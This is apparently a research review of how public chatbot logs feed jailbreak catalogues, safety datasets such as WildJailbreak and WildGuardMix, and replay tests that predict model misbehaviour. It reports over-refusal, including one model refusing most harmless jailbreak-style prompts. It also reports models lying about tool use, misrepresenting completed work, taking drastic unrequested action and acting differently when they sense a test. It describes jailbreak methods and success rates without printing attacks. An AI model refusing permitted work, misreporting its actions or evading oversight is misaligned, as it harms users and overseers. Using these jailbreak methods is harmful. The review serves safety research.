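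The team describes removing duplicate tactics but not duplicate prompts. The examples in the appendix include passages from circulating jailbreaks such as DAN ("Do Anything Now"), so copies did reach this stage. Each copy added about six tactic instances but no new ideas. Copies could also have created extra clusters if GPT-4 described the same passage in different ways.

### Are users more inventive than researchers?

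*WildTeaming at Scale* argues that the logs contain a richer set of tactics than other sources. For comparison, the team ran GPT-4 on the DAN collection and TrustLLM, which supply jailbreak templates, and on prompts from PAIR, TAP and PAP, three methods that use a language model to write jailbreaks. They also included samples from the safety training datasets HH-RLHF, Safety-Tuned Llamas and Safe-RLHF.

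The logs had by far the most clusters, but they also supplied by far the most prompts. The number of clusters was still rising steeply with more prompts. LMSYS-Chat-1M's 7,873 prompts gave 2,526 clusters, and adding WildChat's 8,981 more than doubled the total to 5,688.

For each comparison set, a fair test would draw an equally large random sample of log prompts and count the clusters in it. The paper doesn't report such a test, but its figures are enough to calculate a minimum. Each of the 5,688 clusters appears in at least one of the 16,854 prompts, so a random draw of 500 prompts has at least a 500 in 16,854 chance of including any given cluster. On average, the draw would contain at least about 169 clusters. The last column gives this minimum for each set.

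| Source | Prompts | Tactics per prompt | Clusters | Minimum for as many log prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both logs | 16,854 | 6.26 | 5,688 | – |
| DAN collection | 666 | 6.57 | 510 | 225 |
| TrustLLM | 1,400 | 3.24 | 280 | 472 |
| PAIR | 400 | 4.64 | 162 | 135 |
| TAP | 398 | 4.68 | 149 | 134 |
| PAP | 398 | 3.93 | 118 | 134 |
| HH-RLHF | 500 | 1.77 | 66 | 169 |
| Safety-Tuned Llamas | 500 | 1.82 | 66 | 169 |
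| Safe-RLHF | 500 | 2.07 | 84 | 169 |

The logs come out ahead of TrustLLM, PAP and the three training datasets even after this allowance for size. The published figures don't show whether they also come out ahead of the DAN collection, PAIR and TAP, because the true average for a sample of log prompts could be far above the minimum but could also be below what these three sets achieved.

Filtering is another problem, because the team kept log prompts only if they drew a harmful reply from Tulu2-7B and did not filter the comparison sets this way. The training datasets consist largely of direct requests, so many of their prompts would probably have failed the filter, and the rest might have averaged more tactics. GPT-4 also worked from a starting list of 35 tactics that the team had found in the logs, which may have made it better at recognising log users' tactics.

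The DAN collection further complicates the comparison, because ordinary people posted its 666 prompts on social platforms. These prompts average slightly more tactics than the log prompts, but both sets come from users, and some of the log prompts are copies of ones posted on those platforms.

The comparison does support the narrower conclusion that public safety training data contained few examples of the elaborate prompts people were sending to chatbots, which was useful to know in 2024. Whether users are more inventive than researchers remains open, since many users together can produce a long list of tactics even if most of them invent nothing.

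### What has dated, and the newer logs

The catalogue describes jailbreaks aimed at chatbots from 2023 and early 2024. *WildTeaming at Scale* cites an early version of WildChat with about 570,000 conversations, and acknowledges that its source data may not reflect the full range of real users' tactics. The tools are also outdated, since a modern language model could judge whole conversations, including multi-turn ones, without relying on the old API flags or Tulu2-7B's refusals.

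Piet and colleagues measured how quickly jailbreak data goes out of date. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks from February to December 2023, mostly by sampling archived copies of JailbreakChat according to votes and by relabelling an existing collection whose labels they found inaccurate. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. It still caught most of them, so general-purpose jailbreaks seem to have changed fairly slowly in 2023. The data cover only single-turn prompts, and nine months of drift is weak evidence of how much jailbreaks have changed over three years.

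Zhao and colleagues found 9,845 copied jailbreaks in WildChat, but Piet and colleagues describe it as limited to benign chats and took their harmless messages from it. Unless someone removes the copies first, a detector trained with WildChat messages as harmless examples could learn to treat some well-known jailbreaks as harmless.

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the WildTeaming mining on newer logs. A more recent study by Creo and colleagues uses mostly the same conversations and doesn't catalogue tactics. WildChat-4.8M is the obvious candidate for a repeat, although its automated traffic would need careful handling. Hicke and Tomlinson removed 3,099 addresses that looked like shared networks or had more than 161 conversations. These addresses accounted for 677,000 conversations, about a fifth of their starting data. A study of jailbreaks could not simply copy this rule, because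 it might also remove the most persistent jailbreakers.

The most recent material is in *sharetrawl*, a collection of 244,484 conversations that people had made public from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and six other services. As of its September 2026 update, 104,778 of them were from that year. A cheap language model screened whole conversations, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored those that passed. It placed 1,173 in a "jailbreak" category, with no breakdown by tactic. Unlike in WildTeaming, multi-turn attempts can count. But people tend to share conversations that are funny, impressive or outrageous, so failed jailbreaks are probably scarce. The collection is also smaller, since WildTeaming had about 14 times as many attempts.

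## Turning mined prompts into training data and test sets

Researchers turn the logs into datasets in two ways. They can use the messages as people wrote them, perhaps with new labels or replies. Or they can take only a pattern from the messages, such as a jailbreak tactic, and have a model write new prompts that follow it.

Prompts taken directly from the logs preserve the topics and odd phrasing of real use, but like the logs, they contain plenty of sexual content and little about graver harms. Researchers can have a model write any number of prompts about any danger, but those prompts reflect what the researchers thought people might ask. The best-known safety datasets derived from the logs mostly use model-written prompts, so the "Wild" in their names is a little misleading.

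### The LMSYS test of 50 jailbreak conversations

Zheng and colleagues tested six models on 50 jailbreak prompts taken from users' own messages. The prompts were the "top 5 attempts" against each of ten models on their website. They counted a jailbreak as successful if the Moderation API flagged the model's reply. The last column below is a 95% confidence interval calculated from their percentages.

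| Model | Successful jailbreaks | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 8 of 50 | 16% | 8–29% |
| Claude 2 | 9 of 50 | 18% | 10–31% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17 of 50 | 34% | 22–48% |
| GPT-4 | 17 of 50 | 34% | 22–48% |
| Vicuna-13B | 33 of 50 | 66% | 52–78% |
| Alpaca-13B | 37 of 50 | 74% | 60–84% |

The intervals separate the two models without safety training from the other four, but they leave it unclear whether Llama-2-13B-chat was safer than GPT-4. The interval for the 18-point gap between them would run from about 1 to 35 points if each model had received a separate sample of prompts. Because both received the same prompts, the answer depends on how many prompts worked on both, which the published results don't show. A gap this large would arise by chance only about 0.4% of the time if all eight prompts that worked on Llama also worked on GPT-4, but 11% of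 the time if none of them did.

These calculations also assume that the prompts are independent. Zheng and colleagues kept duplicates when they counted jailbreaks, so if several of the top attempts were versions of one popular prompt, the real uncertainty is larger.

The choice of top attempts has a bigger effect. It makes the test harder than the traffic it came from, so 34% is not an estimate of how often users jailbroke GPT-4. It may also distort comparisons between models. Zheng and colleagues don't define "top", but if it meant the attempts that produced the worst replies, the test would include five prompts that had already jailbroken each of the ten models and none chosen that way for a model released later, so the later model would look safer even if it wasn't.

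Each of the ten models contributed five prompts, whether or not it had safety training. The overall score therefore probably averages over real jailbreaks and plain explicit requests, which GPT-4 could easily refuse.

### WildJailbreak: users' tactics, synthetic requests

*WildTeaming at Scale* used the tactics mined from the logs to create WildJailbreak, a dataset of 261,534 prompts, each paired with a reply. It has four types of prompt.

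| Type | Pairs | Source of the prompt | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | 50,050 | GPT-4 wrote direct requests in 13 risk categories | Refusal written by GPT-3.5 |
| Plain harmless | 50,050 | GPT-4 wrote safe questions that look unsafe or touch on sensitive subjects | Answer written by GPT-3.5 |
| Harmful jailbreak | 82,728 | GPT-4 or the open model Mixtral rewrote a plain harmful request | The refusal from the plain version |
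| Harmless, in the style of a jailbreak | 78,706 | The same rewriting, applied to a plain harmless question | Answer written by GPT-3.5 |

For each rewrite, the team randomly selected two to seven tactics and told the model to apply them. Two classifiers then filtered the rewrites of harmful prompts, discarding any that had drifted off topic or were no longer harmful.

Users didn't write any of the requests in WildJailbreak. They supplied only the tactics, and the team worked from GPT-4's descriptions of those. Because the team combined tactics at random, many of the combinations may never have appeared in a real conversation. The dataset therefore can't be used to learn what people ask chatbots for. Its advantage is that it has many examples for all 13 risk categories.

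The harmless prompts are meant to prevent over-refusal, in which a model refuses safe requests because they resemble dangerous ones. If every jailbreak-style prompt in the training data is followed by a refusal, the model could learn to refuse any prompt written in that style, including harmless ones.

The team also used the rewriting method to attack existing models, which gives some idea of what the mined tactics add. Against GPT-4, it produced a working jailbreak for 79.9% of the harmful requests in a standard test. The rate was 78.6% for PAIR, a method that has a model revise its own attempts and doesn't use logs. The gap was wider when the team required several different jailbreaks for each request. Averaged over targets of one to five different jailbreaks within 30 tries, the success rate was 60.1% for the rewriting method and 44.9% for PAIR. The mined tactics thus did more to vary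 the jailbreaks than to raise the chance of finding one, and variety is useful in training data. Some of that variety may come from drawing new tactics for every attempt, which would also work with a long list of tactics invented by researchers.

### Training on WildJailbreak

To test WildJailbreak, the team trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on 200,000 of its examples, 50,000 of each type, and about 300,000 examples from Tulu2Mix, a dataset for teaching models to follow instructions. They first removed the refusals from Tulu2Mix because some of these responses refused at first and then complied.

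WildTeaming at Scale compares its model trained with WildJailbreak to models trained on the original Tulu2Mix, on Tulu2Mix without refusals, and on that refusal-free mix plus older public safety data. It also includes models trained with only some of WildJailbreak's four types of data.

The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded in three tests. HarmBench contains plainly worded requests, and the DAN test combines harmful requests with jailbreak templates that people had posted online. The WildJailbreak test has 2,000 new jailbreaks from the same process as the training data. The next column shows what share of 250 harmless prompts in the style of a jailbreak each model refused. AlpacaEval measures general helpfulness.

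| Training data | HarmBench | DAN | WildJailbreak | Harmless prompts refused | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Tulu2Mix | 20.8% | 49.7% | 60.4% | 1.6% | 72.7 |
| Tulu2Mix without refusals | 59.1% | 66.0% | 71.0% | 0.8% | 75.9 |
| – plus older safety data | 66.0% | 27.3% | 67.7% | 0.4% | 70.4 |
| – plus all of WildJailbreak's types | 3.1% | 14.0% | 1.7% | 1.6% | 74.6 |
| – plus harmful types only | 5.7% | 36.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% | 73.9 |
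| – plus plain types only | 1.9% | 43.7% | 57.5% | 1.2% | 72.4 |
| – plus jailbreak-style types only | 20.8% | 16.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% | 72.6 |

Adding WildJailbreak greatly reduced the success of harmful requests in all three tests, with little loss of general ability. The AlpacaEval score fell by 1.3 points, and the score on MT-Bench, a test of longer conversations, rose from 5.84 to 6.29.

The drop from 71.0% to 1.7% on WildJailbreak's own test is the least informative, because the training and test prompts came from the same process. The drop from 66.0% to 14.0% on the DAN test is better evidence that the training carries over to other people's jailbreaks. That test isn't entirely independent, though, since some of the mined tactics came from copies of DAN prompts in the logs. The older safety data also included DAN prompts, which may be why it helped on that test but on almost no others.

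The partial versions show why the dataset needs all four types. The model trained only on harmful types refused more than half of the harmless jailbreak-style prompts. But on XSTest, an established test of over-refusal, it refused only 10.0% of the safe prompts, compared with 8.8% for the model trained on all four types. XSTest's prompts are plainly worded, so they don't reveal whether a model has learned to refuse anything resembling a jailbreak.

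Training only on plain requests did little against jailbreaks. A model trained only on jailbreaks still complied with a fifth of HarmBench's plain requests, since the harmful examples in its training data were all elaborate.

The team also varied the amount of safety data, mixing it with only half of Tulu2Mix, or 150,000 general examples, to save computing time. As few as 2,000 safety examples helped a lot, but the model needed up to 60,000 to handle over 95% of prompts properly, with harmful and harmless prompts weighted equally. Earlier published experiments had used at most 2,000.

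These results don't show how much the tactics mined from users contributed, because WildJailbreak also differs from the older safety data in size, subjects and reply quality. The team suspects that reply quality affected the results, since older datasets contain pairs of answers with one marked as better, and even the better one may be poor. A proper test would train a second model on the same number of prompts written with tactics that researchers invented, but the published comparisons don't include one.

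### WildGuardMix and the small share of real prompts

In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) used both methods to build WildGuardMix, a moderation dataset with 86,759 training items and a separate test set, WildGuardTest. They trained a classifier, also called WildGuard, to judge whether a prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal.

Prompts from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M make up 1,888 of WildGuardMix's training items, or 2.2%. Human annotators for older safety datasets wrote another 9,491, and models wrote nearly all the rest. About 40,000 of the synthetic items, almost half of the training set, use WildJailbreak's rewriting method, which reuses tactics from real users' prompts.

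The real prompts also have the weakest labels. Rao and colleagues used the Moderation API, which has low recall, to split them into 944 harmful and 944 harmless prompts. If the harmless prompts were a random sample of traffic like ToxicChat's, about 60 of them would be toxic.

GPT-4 checked the labels on the synthetic items with replies. Rao and colleagues compared its judgements with those of human annotators on 500 items. GPT-4 and the annotators agreed on 92% of labels for harmful prompts, 95% for refusals and 82% for harmful replies.

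WildGuardTest has 1,725 prompts with replies, and three people labelled each one. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.55 for harmful prompts, 0.72 for refusals and 0.50 for harmful replies. The team used the majority label and rechecked items where GPT-4 disagreed with it. Because the labellers agreed only moderately, a classifier is unlikely to score close to 100%.

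All 1,725 test prompts are synthetic, although *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute, describes the test as containing real user interactions.

On WildGuardTest, the classifier's F1 score for harmful prompts was 88.9, slightly above GPT-4's 87.9. On ToxicChat, whose messages come from real users, it scored 70.8 and GPT-4 scored 68.3. The Moderation API scored 12.1 on WildGuardTest and 25.4 on ToxicChat.

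Rao and colleagues then retrained WildGuard without the 1,888 real prompts. The score on WildGuardTest fell only from 88.9 to 88.7, but the score on ToxicChat fell by 10.3 points. The average over five public tests fell by 2.2 points, nearly all of it because of ToxicChat. So a very small number of real messages with doubtful labels made a large difference on real messages but little on synthetic ones.

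This is the best evidence in either project that real prompts contain something the synthetic ones lack. It may overstate the benefit, because ToxicChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M come from the same website and both include conversations from April 2023. WildGuard may have learned patterns specific to that site's users. Testing it on messages from an unrelated chatbot would show whether the benefit extends beyond that site.

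Rao and colleagues also tried WildGuard as a filter in front of a model with little resistance to jailbreaks. WildGuard cut the success rate of WildJailbreak's test prompts from 79.8% to 2.4%, while Llama Guard 2, a competing classifier, cut it to 53.1%. WildGuard had an advantage because much of its training data came from the same rewriting method as the test prompts.

### Later use in open models

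Developers of open models soon adopted both datasets. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes how the Allen Institute retrained Meta's Llama 3.1 models. The first stage used 939,344 prompts, including 50,000 from WildJailbreak, 50,000 from WildGuardMix and 100,000 from WildChat's GPT-4 conversations.

The team measured what each part of the training data contributed by training the 8-billion-parameter model without it. Without the synthetic safety data, about 90% of which came from WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, the model's average score on six safety tests fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while most other skills stayed about the same. Without WildChat's real user messages, its score on AlpacaEval, a test of conversational ability, fell from 12.4 to 7.5, and its safety average rose slightly, to 95.2.

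Two of the six safety tests, WildGuardTest and the WildJailbreak test, use the kind of prompt the model had trained on, which accounts for part of the 18-point benefit.

The Olmo 3 team reused the same material a year later. For the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, they took 41,100 prompts from WildJailbreak, 38,315 from WildGuardMix and 83,054 from WildChat, and generated new replies with DeepSeek R1. These prompts make up about 7% of the 2.27 million in the first stage of the model's instruction training.

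*Olmo 3* also reports scores for many other open models. Higher scores are better in every column of the table. The WildGuardTest column covers only the 749 jailbreak-style prompts in that test set.

| Model | WildJailbreak: harmful prompts refused | WildJailbreak: harmless prompts answered | WildGuardTest: safe replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B Instruct | 76.8% | 96.8% | 99.2% |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 69.1% | 98.0% | 99.6% |
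| Olmo 3 32B Think | 25.6% | 99.7% | 89.4% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | 71.7% | 92.3% | 96.9% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 12.6% | 100.0% | 81.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.4% | 99.5% | 88.4% |
| K2-V2 70B Instruct | 99.6% | 5.7% | 99.3% |

K2-V2 refused almost every prompt that looked like a jailbreak, including about 94% of the harmless ones. It still had the highest safety average in the report's main comparison of 32B reasoning models, at 88.5 against 83.6 for Olmo 3.1. The average combines six tests, and over-refusal of jailbreak-style prompts affects only half of one of them, so it helps to check the results on harmless prompts separately when quoting a safety average.

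Olmo 3 32B Think refused only a quarter of the harmful WildJailbreak prompts, even though its training data included 40,002 prompts from the same dataset. In the original experiment, 1.7% of these prompts succeeded against the Llama 2 model. Safety data made up 40% of the Llama 2 model's training mixture but under 4% of Olmo's. The two reports also scored responses differently. The Olmo team counted refusals, so a harmless answer to a jailbreak would count as a failure. The figures therefore don't show that the newer model is less safe.

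The scores also depend on WildGuard, which the Olmo team used to judge replies in six of their safety tests. The same family of log-derived data is thus used to train the models, test them and build the judge. If WildGuard misclassifies some type of reply, the error could affect all six results without being noticed.

Other groups use the datasets in similar ways. *AprielGuard* (2025), which presents a moderation model, lists both among its datasets. In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Popovic and colleagues (2025) describe a testing platform that they ran on more than 50 models. They split the WildGuard prompts into 971 harmless ones, to measure over-refusal, and 754 harmful ones. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison of current moderation models in partnership with Nvidia, uses three tests from 2023 or 2024: WildGuardTest, ToxicChat and XSTest.

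### What public release costs a test

A public test can end up in training data, a problem called contamination. The Tülu 3 team checked for it by comparing eight-token sequences. They counted a test prompt as contaminated if more than half of its tokens belonged to sequences that also appeared in a single training prompt. To clean their training data, they removed 0.7% of WildJailbreak, 1.1% of WildGuardMix and 5.4% of WildChat's GPT-4 conversations.

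*Tulu 3* reports matches in the raw LMSYS-Chat-1M logs for 90.3% of the prompts in the DAN test, and in WildChat's raw GPT-4 conversations for 54.0%. This overlap could happen without a leak because users had been pasting the same public templates into the chatbots. A developer who trains on either log without removing the matches will therefore train on much of the test.

Contamination doesn't always raise scores. The Olmo 3 team ran one stage of training twice, once with the contaminated text and once without. The model trained with the contaminated text scored clearly higher on some tests, but the other model did better on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. These tests measured knowledge and reasoning, so the results don't show how much contamination inflates a safety score.

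Even after copies are removed, a model can still be familiar with the style of the test prompts. *ReSI* (2026), a study of safety training, uses WildJailbreak for both training and testing, and labels the test "in-distribution", meaning similar to the training data. It adds separate tests for other kinds of attack. This is a sensible way to keep using the dataset.

Training on WildGuardMix and testing on WildJailbreak still leaves overlap between the training and test data. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) used WildGuardMix to train a detector that reads a model's internal activity. The detector scored 98.4 on WildJailbreak. After a reviewer asked about the overlap, they retested it on the 412 WildJailbreak prompts least similar to the training data, and the score fell to 95.7.

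Some of that drop reflects harder prompts, because Llama Guard 3, which was not trained on WildGuardMix, also fell, from 96.4 to 94.8. The new detector's lead over it shrank from 2.0 points to 0.9, while its lead over another classifier, ShieldGemma 2, stayed at 1.5. Mohammad and Bayazıt conclude that familiarity gives only a modest advantage. Their results fit that conclusion, but 412 prompts are too few to measure differences of about a point.

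Researchers can also change a public test so much that its name no longer identifies what they measured. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) pools WildGuardMix's training and test items and splits a sample of 60,000 into new sets. About 98% of the pool comes from the original training set, so almost all items in the new test lack the careful human labels of WildGuardTest.

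*Trust The Typical* (2026) compares detectors, including WildGuard and the multilingual PolyGuard, on WildGuardMix. It counts every jailbreak-style prompt as harmful, even those that Rao and colleagues wrote to be harmless, so a detector would lose points for correctly labeling those prompts safe. It takes its safe examples from other datasets. Neither paper's scores are comparable with the original ones.

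Finally, a test stops being useful when most models score near the maximum. On WildGuardTest's 749 jailbreak-style prompts, OLMo 2 7B scores 99.2% and Olmo 3 7B scores 99.6%, a difference of three prompts. WildJailbreak's harmful prompts still distinguished open models well at the end of 2025, with scores from below 15% to nearly 100%. The same dataset is nearly too easy for classifiers, which only have to recognise a harmful prompt.

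The three classifiers that scored above 96 on WildJailbreak in Mohammad and Bayazıt's comparison scored only between 71.8 and 78.9 on ToxicChat. This is partly because harmful prompts make up most of the WildJailbreak test, while only about 7% of ToxicChat's messages are toxic, so even a low rate of false alarms hurts precision on ToxicChat. ToxicChat's labels also follow its makers' own definition of toxicity, which a classifier trained on another definition can't match exactly. But the drop that Rao and colleagues saw after removing real prompts suggests that some of the gap comes from differences between people's messages and synthetic ones. If so, a classifier's score on WildJailbreak will overstate how well it works on a real chatbot's traffic.

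## Replaying public conversations to predict how a new model behaves

Real and synthetic messages can also give different results when researchers test a chatbot rather than a classifier. With replay, researchers can test a new model on real conversations by having it write the next reply. The logged replies themselves show only how the old models behaved. For example, *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) examines 100,000 WildChat conversations, and all the failures it finds are by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

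Real conversations could have four advantages over researcher-written prompts. They may include requests that nobody thought to test. Their wording and context are natural. A random sample of them preserves how often each kind of request comes up. They should also contain fewer signs of a test, which should reduce evaluation awareness. Each advantage could exist without the others. For example, a hand-picked set of real prompts has natural wording but doesn't show how often each kind of request comes up.

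### How replay works

In the OpenAI study *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) drew about 100,000 conversations at random from WildChat. They removed the last chatbot reply from each one and had a new model write a replacement. A judge model, GPT-5 Thinking, then checked each new reply for 19 kinds of unwanted behaviour. They took the share of replies flagged for each behaviour as their prediction of how often the new model would behave that way with real users.

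Eleven of the categories cover disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other eight, which OpenAI calls misalignment, include lying about tools, hiding uncertainty and claiming to have finished work that the model hasn't done.

Because the new model writes only one reply, replay misses anything that would have happened later in the conversation. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns and saw no meaningful improvement in their estimates, though they describe those experiments as preliminary.

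The rarest behaviour that replay can reliably detect depends on the sample size. If a behaviour has a true rate of p, the chance that it never appears in n replies is (1 − p)ⁿ, or approximately e^(−np). In 100,000 replies, a behaviour with a true rate of 0.001% would appear once on average, but it has about a 37% chance of not appearing at all. To have a 95% chance of appearing at least once, a behaviour needs an np of about 3, which here means a true rate of about 0.003%.

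Estimating how often a behaviour occurs takes more cases than detecting it. If the judge finds ten cases, the 95% confidence interval for the expected count runs from about 5 to 18, so chance alone can make the estimate wrong by nearly a factor of two.

These calculations assume that the conversations are independent, and many in WildChat are not. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a study of how models explain their behaviour, reports large families of near-identical automated prompts in WildChat and keeps at most five prompts with the same first 100 characters. A sample with such copies is less informative than one with the same number of independent conversations, but removing them changes the frequencies that random sampling is supposed to preserve.

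### Predicting rates from private data

Williams and colleagues first tested replay on OpenAI's production data. To predict how GPT-5.4 would behave, they had it continue conversations that users had held with GPT-5.2. They later compared the predictions with GPT-5.4's real traffic. They had revised their method after the model's release, but finalized the predictions before looking at the real rates. The table gives some of the results per 100,000 replies.

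| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Prediction for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Using the browser as a calculator | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) tested predictions across three model releases and 20 categories. The predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5.

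Many rates hardly change from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4, assuming that nothing had changed since GPT-5.2 worked about as well as replay. Replay was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It was more useful where behaviour had changed, and was closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rate rose or fell by at least a factor of 1.5.

Williams and colleagues also compared replay with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", an existing test used in launch decisions, on 13 cases in which the rate of some disallowed content had changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between models. Replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 cases, and Challenging Prompts did so in seven. Three of the six cases that Challenging Prompts missed were for extremism, where none of the models had failed any of its prompts, so it could not detect a change.

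The prompts in that test also came from real users, but OpenAI had picked them because earlier models had responded badly. Both methods therefore had natural wording, so it can't be the reason for replay's advantage here. The advantage probably comes from random sampling, which would support the claim about frequencies but not a general claim that real prompts are better.

The worst errors came mostly from differences between the replay environment and the real product. Williams and colleagues showed this by using GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations, which should have reproduced its real rates. Without the errors this check revealed, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

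### Predicting rates from WildChat

Outsiders don't have recent production data, so Sheahan and Carroll tested whether WildChat could replace it. They replayed WildChat conversations using five OpenAI models: o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They treated estimates from OpenAI's production data, based on at least about 200,000 conversations per model, as the true rates.

The predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.65. In 95% of cases, the prediction was within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the real rate. A prediction of 10 cases per 100,000 replies could therefore mean a real rate from about 1 to 110. Because the rates spanned four orders of magnitude, the predictions can still separate common failures from rare ones, but they are too rough to check whether a model stays below a particular limit.

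Some of this error is unavoidable with 100,000 conversations. GPT-5.4's real rate for self-harm was 3.7 per 100,000 replies, so even a perfect replay would usually produce only a few cases.

Companies also rarely show outside researchers a model's full reasoning. The judge in the main analysis could read it, which helps it detect, for example, whether a model concealed its uncertainty. Across the misalignment categories, the average prediction was off by a factor of 3.6 when the judge could see the reasoning and 4.0 when it couldn't. For concealed uncertainty, hiding the reasoning roughly tripled the error.

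Williams and colleagues report smaller errors (2.5-fold with the reasoning and 3.1-fold without) because they include only GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so the predictions for o3 and GPT-5 must have been considerably worse. For these three newer models, the average error across all categories was 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent production data.

Predictions from WildChat were least accurate in six categories, including lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work. Sheahan and Carroll link these categories to agentic use, where a model uses tools to carry out longer tasks. The errors were about 37 times larger than in the other categories. Most predictions in the six categories can't have been that far off, though, because only about five of all 95 predictions (five models times 19 categories) were off by more than a factor of 11. A few very large errors probably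 account for the 37-fold figure.

WildChat's shortage of agentic work is a more likely cause of the agentic errors than small counts, because four of the six behaviours occur more than 200 times per 100,000 replies in GPT-5.4's traffic. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user turns, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Free access may also have made WildChat's users unusual by attracting people with sensitive or disallowed tasks, as *Trust No Bot* (2024) warns.

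WildChat was somewhat useful for predicting which models behave better. Williams and colleagues used it to predict which of two models would have the lower rate in a category, and were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Sheahan and Carroll ranked the models within each category and found an average rank correlation of 0.57 with the rankings from production data, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

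Outside researchers may not achieve the same accuracy. OpenAI ran the WildChat replays with the same safety systems as its product, while outsiders usually have only an API, which may behave differently. The same judge graded both the replayed and the real replies, so any consistent mistake it made would affect both rates and leave the correlation high. OpenAI could check the predictions only for its own models. Williams and colleagues caution that WildChat, which consists of conversations with older OpenAI models, may predict the behaviour of OpenAI's models better than that of other companies' models.

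### A failure nobody had thought to test

The best evidence that replay can reveal unexpected failures is "calculator hacking", OpenAI's name for GPT-5.1 using its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. A researcher writing safety prompts would be unlikely to think of testing for this, and the old replies would contain no sign of it.

When Sheahan and Carroll replayed WildChat with GPT-5.1, the habit appeared about as often as it had in production. Ordinary questions from 2023 and 2024 were enough to reveal a fault that a new model had acquired in training. This suggests outside researchers could replay WildChat with a model soon after its release to look for behaviour that its developer hasn't reported.

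Researchers who replay public conversations would still need to notice the misbehaviour among thousands of ordinary replies. Sheahan and Carroll already knew what to look for in WildChat. Williams and colleagues ran an automated search for new kinds of misbehaviour on replayed production data, and conclude that it would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. But they ran the search after the release, and calculator hacking was fairly common, so this one success gives little idea of how many subtler failures such a search would miss.

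Calculator hacking also produced the largest error in the GPT-5.4 predictions. The real rate was 21 times the predicted one, even though the replay used recent private conversations. Replay can therefore reveal a behaviour but give a badly wrong estimate of how common it is, especially when the behaviour depends on tools.

### What natural context changes

Studies of automated auditing offer some evidence that natural context affects a model's behaviour. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) describes Petri, a widely used auditing tool that involves three models. The researcher chooses a behaviour to look for, and an auditor model invents a scenario and plays the user and any tools, writing everything the target model sees. The target responds, and a judge model grades the result.

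*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) made these scenarios more realistic. The auditor wrote several versions of each step, a copy of the target criticised them, and the audit continued with the most convincing one.

The change affected both how often models misbehaved and what they did wrong. In the ordinary audits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to refuse openly harmful requests. When the auditor placed the harm within routine work, the model went along with it more often, sometimes after noting the problem in its reasoning. GPT-5.5 appeared safer in the realistic audits. Much of its worst behaviour in the ordinary audits was drastic action nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator, and the realistic audits never created the situations in which it did this.

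Some of the difference may come from the audits drifting away from their assigned scenarios as they became more realistic. GPT-5.5's audits drifted most, but its bad behaviour also declined in the audits that stayed on topic. The scenarios were still synthetic, so the study supports using natural context but doesn't show that it has to come from real logs.

Agentic work is harder to replay because a model's next step depends on what its tools return. Williams and colleagues replayed about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, using another model to imitate the tools. When that model had little information, its imitation fooled a judge only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the judge were guessing, when the model also had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.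 WildChat doesn't provide comparable information for imitating tools.

In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took 100 sessions from SWE-Chat, a public collection of real coding-agent sessions, and cut each at a natural point. An auditor model then wrote the next user messages and tool results, steering towards a chosen situation. In one situation, the agent's own login fails and a colleague's login details are in a nearby file.

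Lim and Neo had a judge compare these audits with other real sessions and choose the more realistic transcript. The judge chose the audits 42% of the time, almost as often as it chose the complete sessions that the openings came from (43%). It chose audits written entirely from scratch only 29% of the time, so real openings made the audits much more convincing. The results can't show how often trouble occurs in ordinary use, because the auditor steers every session towards it.

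### Whether models take replay for a test

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in three ways. They asked GPT-5.2 whether each conversation came from real use or a test. They also used monitoring models to search the reasoning for explicit mentions of an alignment test and, separately, for any reasoning about oversight. The written tests covered coding, mathematics, cheating on tasks and scheming (secretly working against the developer's intentions).

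| Measure | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Written tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | Within 2.6-fold of the real rate | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
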